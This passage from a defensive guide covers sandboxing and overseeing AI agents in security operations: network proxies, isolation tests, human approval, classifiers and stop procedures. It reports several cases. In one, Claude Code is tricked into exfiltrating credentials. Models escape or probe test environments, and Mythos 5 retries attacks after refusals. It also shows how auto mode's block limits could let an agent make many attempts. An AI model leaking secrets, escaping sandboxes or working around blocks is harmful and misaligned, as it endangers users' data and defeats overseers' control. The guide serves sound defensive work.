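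In an Anthropic exercise, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a harmless-looking task that included sending the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Its training didn't help much, because the instruction came from the user, as legitimate instructions do. Keeping the credentials file out of the sandbox or blocking the outside server would have prevented the theft every time.

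Teams often bring secrets into the sandbox by accident, because code folders contain settings files with database passwords and access keys. Making the folder read-only doesn't stop the agent from reading them. Anthropic suggests copying in only the source files the agent needs. This is harder in a SOC, where the evidence itself may contain stolen passwords. A team can scan logs for credentials before giving the logs to the agent, but no scan will find every credential, so the network rules still have to stop the agent from using any the scan misses.

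An agent can still use a credential that it can't read. If the proxy attaches an administrator's key to every request to the ticketing system, the agent can delete tickets without seeing the key. The credential's permissions should be narrow, and the proxy should block the methods and paths that the task doesn't need.

### Destroying the environment after each task

When a team reuses a sandbox, one task can affect the next. Malware from the first case may still be running, a planted note may mislead the agent in the second, and one customer's files may end up in another customer's report. AI Engineer's *Sandboxes and Execution Isolation* warns that reusing a sandbox doesn't reset it. Deleting a few folders isn't enough, because the agent's code may have changed a program or left a process running. A team should build a new sandbox from a clean image for each task and delete it afterwards.

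*Sandman* (2026), a service that runs sandboxes for training agents, created a sandbox in a median of 2.2 seconds, or 3.7 seconds with rules restricting incoming and outgoing network traffic. That is a small delay for a search that takes hours, but it adds up if a harness creates a new sandbox for every command.

The team should copy out the logs, results and any evidence before deleting the sandbox, and store them where the agent can't edit them. Snapshots save a sandbox so that it can resume later, but one taken after malware has run will restore the malware too. Deleting the sandbox doesn't undo effects outside it, such as an email the agent has sent or a package it has published.

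### Anthropic's reference harness

Anthropic's Defending Code harness, described earlier, applies most of these ideas. According to *defending-code-reference-harness*, a setup script installs gVisor, builds the agents' container images and verifies the isolation. The harness then compiles the target program into an image before the agents start, so they have little need for the internet.

Each agent runs in its own gVisor container and can reach only the Claude interface. An agent searching for memory errors feeds malformed inputs to the program until one of them crashes it in three out of three runs. The verifier works in a fresh container and receives only that input, so if the first agent has edited the program to make its attack work, the input fails in the clean copy.

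The commands that start these agents will not run outside the sandbox unless somebody explicitly overrides the check. This default is useful because people forget setup steps, especially when they move a harness to a new machine. The interactive parts of the harness that only read and write files can run without a sandbox if a person approves each tool use.

A team that copies the design should set the proxy to accept only the team's own key, because the one permitted destination is the interface through which files left Cowork. Scheduled jobs shouldn't have the override. According to the README, nobody maintains the code, so the team has to keep gVisor and the images up to date itself.

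The harness's patches are also useful only outside the sandbox, and gVisor can't protect the product from a harmful patch once somebody adds it, so a person still has to review every fix.

### Taking earlier actions into account

The rules described so far apply to each request separately. An agent might legitimately need to read customer records and to contact an outside website, but doing the first and then the second could leak the records. In October, AWS released an open-source tool that can forbid this combination. *Strands Box* (Zorz, 2026) describes how it works.

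Strands Box runs the agent under Seatbelt and sends its activity through four checkpoints, for shell commands, Python code, MCP tools and network traffic. Each checkpoint checks an action against a policy engine before it runs, and the engine blocks anything that no rule allows. All four checkpoints write to one shared history, so the engine can take into account what the agent did earlier with a different tool. For example, if the agent reads a customer file with a Python script and then tries to contact a website with a shell command, the engine blocks the request because of the earlier read.

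Rules can also require actions to happen in a certain order or limit their total. For example, a rule can let an agent publish code only after the tests pass, or spend at most $100 a day through a payment service. In AWS's demonstration, an incident-response agent may post to Slack three times in ten minutes. A fourth post within that time fails with an error that names the rule, so the agent can wait instead of looking for another way to post.

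This approach doesn't require the engine to detect customer data in an outgoing message, which would be difficult if the agent had summarised or encoded it. But once the agent has read a single customer file, the rule blocks even harmless requests to websites. A team could reduce this problem by using one agent to read customer files and another to make web requests, as long as the first passes only a limited answer to the second.

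Strands Box has other limits. If a team gives the agent direct access to files, that access bypasses the engine, so the history doesn't record when the agent reads them. The rules are also hard to write. AWS suggests having a coding agent write them, but a person should then test what they block. Marc Brooker, the AWS engineer who wrote about the design, acknowledges that it relies on more trusted code than simpler sandboxes do. A bug in that code could let an agent get past the policy. The tool is still a developer preview for Macs with Apple chips, so teams can't run it on Linux servers yet.

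### Tests to run before the agent starts

A sandbox can be labelled as blocking network traffic without actually blocking it. *Sandman* reports that six running sandboxes labelled to deny outgoing traffic could all reach the internet. The label worked only with a modified version of one component, which installed the actual block. In an earlier setup, the outgoing block worked, but an unrelated container could send commands into the sandboxes.

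Before the model gets its first turn, the harness should try the forbidden routes from inside the sandbox:

| Test | Required result |
|---|---|
| Contact an unlisted server that the team owns, by name and by numeric address | Both attempts fail |
| Remove the proxy setting and try again | Still fails |
| Look up a unique name under a domain the team owns | The domain's name server receives no query |
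| Contact the cloud provider's metadata service, which can hand out credentials | No answer |
| Send a request from a neighbouring sandbox | Refused |
| Use a forbidden method, or another account's key, at a permitted service | The proxy refuses |
| Contact the model's interface in the normal way | Succeeds |
| Search the files and settings for a fake password placed on the host | Not found |
| Write outside the workspace | Fails |
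| Ask for the kernel's version | gVisor's or the virtual machine's, not the host's |
| Leave a file, then destroy and recreate the sandbox | The file is gone |
| Start the harness without its sandbox | It refuses |

Checking that the permitted connection succeeds is as important as checking that the blocked ones fail. If the sandbox's network is broken, every blocked route will appear to pass its test, and somebody may later repair the network by opening it too widely.

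Some of these tests are quick enough for every run. *Arctic-SWE* tries to reach three metadata addresses whenever a sandbox starts, and aborts the run if any responds. The slower tests can run after each change to the image, the proxy or the network. The team should use a harmless server of its own as the unlisted target, rather than someone else's.

The tests also have to run under the agent's final policy, because preparation may need wider access, for example to download packages. *Avalon-M1*'s proxy switches to the agent's policy before the agent's first command and closes every connection opened under the old one. Otherwise, a program started during setup could stay connected to the internet. The proxy also has a mode that blocks nothing, like Prismor's observe mode. Trying a forbidden connection would show at once if somebody had left that mode on.

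Passing every test shows only that the tested routes are closed. A capable agent may find one that nobody tested, so repeated attempts to reach forbidden destinations in the proxy's log should trigger an alert.

### Copies and live systems

Even when all these controls work, the sign-in agent can mistakenly disable a travelling employee's account. The sandbox allows the request because it is correctly formed, goes to an approved destination and carries a valid credential.

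Many security tasks have one part that can use a copy and another that has to touch the live system:

| On a copy | On the live system |
|---|---|
| Find a flaw and test a patch | Install the patch |
| Run a malware sample and list what it changes | Isolate the infected computer |
| Try a detection rule on old logs | Switch the rule on |
| Attack a replica of the customer portal | Test the portal itself |
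| Replay a suspicious sign-in | Disable the account |

A team can give a sandboxed agent plenty of freedom to work on copies. If the agent wrecks a replica of the portal, the team can delete it and build another. The agent can therefore try risky patches or unfamiliar tools without asking anyone, and much of an agent's value comes from this freedom.

But the copy has to be fully separate from the original, unlike the staging environment at PocketOS. A copied system often contains live passwords, addresses of production servers and real customers' data. The team should replace the passwords and data with invented values, and the sandbox should block every route to production in case the team misses something.

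Testing on a replica also misses some problems, and somebody eventually has to act on the real system. A patch that passes every test on the replica may fail under live traffic, and a penetration test of the replica won't find a mistake that exists only in the live firewall.

For that step, *Containing the Autonomous Operator* gives the agent's container no route to the interface that manages the live cluster of machines. The agent can only send requests to tool servers, which hold the credentials and make the changes. The outcome then depends on the tool servers' rules about targets and limits, like those in the sign-in agent's policy.

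## When should a person approve an action, and how can it be stopped or undone?

An agent should act without approval when a mistake would do little harm and be easy to undo, and when a delay would help the attacker. A person should approve any action that could do serious or lasting harm. But attackers can spread through a network in minutes, while people need time to review requests and often approve them without checking carefully.

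### Is there time to ask?

Breakout time is the time an intruder takes to get from the first computer they enter to another. For criminal intruders it averaged 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest breakout took 27 seconds, according to CrowdStrike (2026). SecurityBrief's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026) reports that data theft in one intrusion began within four minutes of the first access.

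Attackers who use AI agents can also recover quickly from a block. *AI agents are making security’s breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) describes an attack on an Argentine healthcare organisation. Its defences blocked the attacker's agent, which changed tactics 29 seconds later and went after the domain controller, the server that manages the network's accounts. Seventeen minutes after that, it had five password hashes (scrambled passwords that an attacker may be able to crack). An analyst who took half an hour to approve containment would have been too late. Automatically ending one session early may also remove the need to isolate ten servers later.

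One reason to require approval is that the agent makes mistakes and can carry them out within seconds. In the earlier example with 10,000 alerts, 99 of the agent's 194 containments were wrong. An analyst may know that an employee is at a conference or that a server can't go offline during surgery. Approval also makes it harder for an attacker to trick the agent into locking out staff.

Some attacks leave enough time to ask a person for approval. *AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports a case from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, in which AI agents helped an attacker breach a company's network in just under ten hours. A ten-minute wait for approval would probably have made little difference in that case. The 27-second record is also a weak argument for automation, because an agent that has to search several logs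 before acting might be too slow as well.

### What the vendors' settings do

According to CrowdStrike's *Charlotte AI*, the company's ready-made agents by default only produce information, summaries and recommendations, until an authorised member of the security team configures them to do more. The customer can then let an action run by itself or make it wait for approval. This default is sensible, but it protects a customer only until somebody changes it, and CrowdStrike promotes responding "at machine speed" on the same page.

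Microsoft says Perception requests approval before taking critical actions, but doesn't define "critical." The company advises customers to start with focused, low-risk uses and to automate more as their confidence grows.

### How carefully do people review requests?

Claude Code used to ask users by default before it ran commands or changed files. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% in a later count reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests were probably harmless, so these rates alone don't show that people were careless.

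In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced one request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in the session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an analyst would. Still, such a steep decline is worrying for a SOC where one person may review requests all night.

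Some people avoid the requests altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the permission checks switched off.

Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them for a whole job, but only 3% of its individual requests. Some of those rejections must have been about taste, not safety. Even so, a security team would probably get better human review by asking for approval of the whole response plan once than by asking about each step, provided that the harness then blocks any call the plan didn't include.

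### What an automatic classifier changes

To reduce this fatigue, Anthropic built auto mode, in which a classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and dangerous, reviews the agent's riskier tool calls. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's calls, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. Those explanations therefore can't lead it to approve a dangerous action, and text planted in a log can't reach it directly.

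The classifier blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that the classifier had allowed, so adding their review would have raised the share caught to 89.6%.

Dangerous actions from real work are harder to recognise. Anthropic tested an early version of the classifier on 52 cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and it missed 17% of them. It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated something the user had said earlier as permission. For instance, a request to "clean up" some work doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite the work's history.

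Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, which include many containment actions. A classifier could detect that an agent asked to investigate a sign-in is about to delete an account, but it couldn't determine whether the account's owner is really travelling, because that information isn't in the instructions or the tool calls.

### Sixteen hours of review a day

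Suppose the agent from the earlier example handles its 10,000 alerts in a day and a person reviews all 194 proposed containments. At five minutes each, the reviews take 970 minutes, or about 16 hours, which is a full working day for two analysts.

Those reviews would probably be poor. Over three shifts, each reviewer would see about 65 requests, more than the number at which the Claude Code testers caught only 5% of dangerous commands. In Bono's phishing trial, analysts agreed with 54% of the agent's false alarms. At that rate, the reviewers would approve about 53 of the 99 wrong containments.

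Waiting times depend on how the requests arrive. If they came at random and one reviewer was always on duty, the average request would wait about five minutes before its five-minute review. But false alarms can come in clusters. If the misread software update in the earlier example produced 99 requests in one morning, a single reviewer would need more than eight hours to clear them, and a request about a real intruder could be at the back of the queue. Grouping requests with the same cause would shorten the wait considerably, but one careless approval could then lock out 99 people.

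Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even the company's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

The obvious remedy is to ask for approval less often. InfoQ (2026) reports that Claude Code made 84% fewer permission requests after Anthropic added a sandbox. A SOC can't sandbox a live account, but it can let the mildest actions run without approval. If 150 of the 194 proposals involved only ending sessions, reviewing the other 44 would take less than four hours.

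### A rule for acting without approval

Whether an action should wait depends on the cost of a wrong action, the cost of delay, and how completely somebody can reverse the action. Let q be the chance that the containment is right, and D the harm a real attacker would do while the request waits. Let C be the harm from a wrong containment that nobody reverses, and r the share of that harm that reversing it prevents. If reviewers caught every mistake, automatic action would be better when:

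```
(1 − q) × C × (1 − r)  <  q × D
```

The left side is the expected harm from acting on a false alarm, and the right side is the expected harm from making a real attack wait. In the example, q is 95 out of 194, or about 49%, so the two harms have almost equal weight. The agent should then act if the harm left over from a mistake is smaller than the harm from waiting.

Suppose an employee loses four hours of work when her account is wrongly disabled and nobody notices. If the account comes back automatically after 30 minutes, she loses only half an hour, so r is 7/8. Without the automatic return, acting at once makes sense only if the delay would harm the company more than losing about four hours of her work. The automatic return lowers that threshold to about half an hour.

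Real reviewers miss mistakes, which makes approval less valuable. If they catch only half, the left side of the formula halves, and more of the mild actions should run automatically. If an action would be disastrous, approval isn't enough protection, so the agent shouldn't have a tool that can take it.

Nobody can estimate these harms exactly, so the formula is mainly useful for ranking actions. It also uses averages, which are a bad guide when the worst case is a patient's death. An attacker who deliberately triggers containments can push q close to zero, so the earlier requirement for evidence the attacker couldn't have written still applies.

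| Action | Harm if wrong | Harm from delay | Can somebody reverse it? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End an ordinary user's session | A few minutes and any unsaved work | The intruder keeps reading her email | Almost completely | Automatic, with a cap |
| Disable an ordinary account | Hours of lost work | The intruder signs in again | The account, but not the lost hours | Approval, or automatic for 30 minutes |
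| Isolate a hospital's patient record server | Doctors can't see records, and a patient could die | The attack may spread to other servers | The connection, but not missed treatment | Approval by security and clinical staff |
| Delete data | Possibly permanent loss | Usually little, if the agent can quarantine the data | Only from a backup | Forbidden |

The sign-in agent's policy described earlier requires a person's approval before the agent disables any account. A team could reasonably loosen that rule for ordinary accounts once automatic return works, but it should keep the protected list and the hourly cap.

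The hospital server is the hardest of the four because both kinds of mistake could be terrible. The hospital should settle most of the decision before an attack, including who is on call and how the wards will work without the server. It could also give the agent a narrower action to take while it waits for approval, such as blocking the server's internet connections but leaving the wards connected. If nobody answers, the harness should never treat the silence as approval and should call the next person on the list.

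Moving a suspicious file to quarantine stops the threat about as well as deleting it, and an analyst can put the file back.

### What the approver needs to see

An approval request for the finance employee's account might look like this:

```
ILLUSTRATION ONLY
Action:       disable account 48213 (finance employee), 30 minutes
Evidence:     unknown device              [device register]
              new rule forwards invoices  [mailbox log]
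Against:      password and second factor were correct
Not checked:  travel calendar (agent has no access)
Effect:       she can't work, and the payroll run is due at 09:00
To undo:      "restore" button, took 1 minute in the last rehearsal
No answer:    second analyst called after 10 minutes
```

The harness should fill in the action and the account from the tool call, because the agent's description of it could be wrong. Naming the source of each piece of evidence lets the analyst spot anything an outsider could have written. The line about what the agent didn't check may be the most useful, since the analyst can often check those things with a phone call.

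An approval request has to show what the agent wants to do, but it should present the evidence without the agent's argument, at least at first. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 50 specialists analysed data with an AI coding agent. For each of four decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, and 77% repeated its talking points when they had to justify their choices. Yet more than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. Following the agent wasn't a mistake here, since both options were reasonable, but a company that relies on independent human judgement may be getting less of it than it thinks.

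An approval should cover one action on one account for a limited time. The harness can enforce this by comparing the call it is about to run with the one the analyst approved, and requesting a new approval if they differ.

A team can test its reviewers by copying Anthropic's experiment. The team occasionally adds a false request to the queue, makes sure that approving it does nothing, and counts how many of these requests the reviewers catch.

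### What the log must record

TechRepublic advises teams to check that an agent's inputs, decisions, approvals and outcomes form a complete audit record. For each action that changes something, the log should contain:

- the alert, the evidence the agent read, and the versions of its model, instructions and policy
- the exact tool call and the policy's answer, even if the policy refused it
- the person who approved it, what the request showed, and how long the review took
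- the state before and after the action, when the action expires, and who reversed it.

The log should include refused calls, because a series of them may be the first sign that an agent is trying to get around a limit. Review times can show that approval has become a formality, for example when an analyst approves most requests within two seconds, which is too fast to read the evidence.

Kelly's *Anthropic Audited 141,006 Eval Runs* describes a commercial tool, Waxell Observe, that logs refused attempts and ends each run with a summary comparing the agent's changes with its limits. The tool relies on the agent's own code to report those changes, so it misses any the code doesn't report. A team should compare any such summary with the logs of the systems the agent changed.

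### Building a stop that works

Closing the agent's window may stop very little. The model might have passed a task to another agent or started a workflow that runs elsewhere, and a scheduled trigger could launch a new run five minutes later. A proper stop has to deal with all of these:

```python
# ILLUSTRATION ONLY
def stop(agent):
    policy.refuse_all(agent)      # no new tool calls
    triggers.switch_off(agent)    # no new runs
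    credentials.revoke(agent)     # tokens, and the secret that renews them
    queue.cancel(agent)           # waiting tasks, handoffs and workflows
    sandbox.freeze(agent)         # halt its programs, keep the evidence
    return log.changes(agent)     # what somebody may need to undo
```

The harness refuses new calls first because that takes effect at once, while revoking credentials can take longer. Some systems accept a revoked token until it expires, so short-lived tokens make the stop faster. The last step matters because a request the agent sent just before the stop may still go through.

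Stopping the agent shouldn't automatically reverse its containment actions, since some may be holding back a real intruder. An analyst can review them and reverse the ones that were mistakes.

Any analyst on duty should be able to stop the agent without finding an administrator. Because an intruder may also want to stop it, the stop should page a second person and send new alerts to analysts or to simple playbooks. Columbus lists agent revocation time among six measures that might replace breakout time. A team can measure it in a drill by timing from when someone presses the stop button until every connected system refuses the agent's requests.

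### Anthropic's automatic blocking

In August 2026, Anthropic introduced a classifier that can stop a model without waiting for a person. It checks whether the model is trying to escape its test environment, probing it aggressively or unexpectedly reaching the internet. If it detects such behavior, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic uses the classifier in its internal hacking evaluations and has put a similar one in some training environments, with changes meant to avoid teaching models to evade it.

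Anthropic called the measures for its evaluations preliminary. At the end of August, some high-risk training environments were still paused pending manual review or an updated classifier. Anthropic reported in September that the new blocking reliably catches the behaviour in its earlier break-ins, but the company had built it after finding three of the four break-ins, so this doesn't show how it would handle new kinds of behaviour.

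Those incidents are a harder test for auto mode because Anthropic didn't design it for them. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's, perhaps because that attack looked like a normal exercise. Auto mode hands control to a person after it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. If it blocked a steady 7% of actions, an agent could attempt nearly 300 before reaching the limit of 20.

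In a few reruns, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company after a refusal, while Mythos 5 often tried something similar again. It is therefore safer to end a penetration-testing agent's task, as the August classifier does, than to let the agent look for another route. Ending a defensive agent's task leaves an alert half-investigated, so the harness should pass the case to an analyst.

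The person who receives an alert can still misjudge it. Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms. Those warnings came from a different system, but a reviewer could make the same mistake with an alert about a blocked tool call. Keeping the block in place until someone gives a reason for lifting it reduces the damage from a tired reviewer's mistake.

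### Starting small, expiring and recovering

A team should give an agent its powers in stages. After a trial in which it cannot act, the sign-in agent might end sessions only for the IT department, whose staff will recognise a mistake and know whom to call. The team could then extend this to the whole company, and later allow 30-minute account lockouts. It could move on after a month with no lockout of a protected account and no more than two sessions wrongly ended per week. This is a better criterion than "confidence", which is vague and tends to grow whenever nothing goes visibly wrong. The team should also decide in advance what would send the agent back a stage.

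Caps work best when the capped actions also expire. An agent limited to five lockouts an hour could still lock out 120 people in a day if nobody restored their accounts. If each lockout ends after 30 minutes and the cap applies to any 60-minute period, no more than five people are locked out at once.

The expiry timer has to run outside the agent so that it still works if the agent crashes or is stopped. It should also warn an analyst a few minutes before the containment expires, because the containment may be justified. Restoring the finance employee's account with the same password would let the intruder back in, so the system should require her to prove her identity and choose a new password. Expiry is more dangerous for an infected computer, which could spread malware as soon as it reconnects, so in that case the timer should alert a person and leave the computer isolated.

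Undoing an agent's actions is separate from repairing the agent. CrowdStrike lets customers return an agent to an earlier version, but that won't restore the accounts the newer version disabled. To restore them, the team needs the saved state from the log and a recovery tool with its own credential, because stopping the agent revokes the agent's credential.

The team should rehearse these procedures on test accounts and a spare computer, preferably at night with the people who would be on duty. It should also use the results when setting the rule for which actions the agent may take automatically. If restoring an account takes two hours because only one administrator has the rights and she is asleep, the team should count the harm of losing the account for two hours, even if the manual gives a shorter time.
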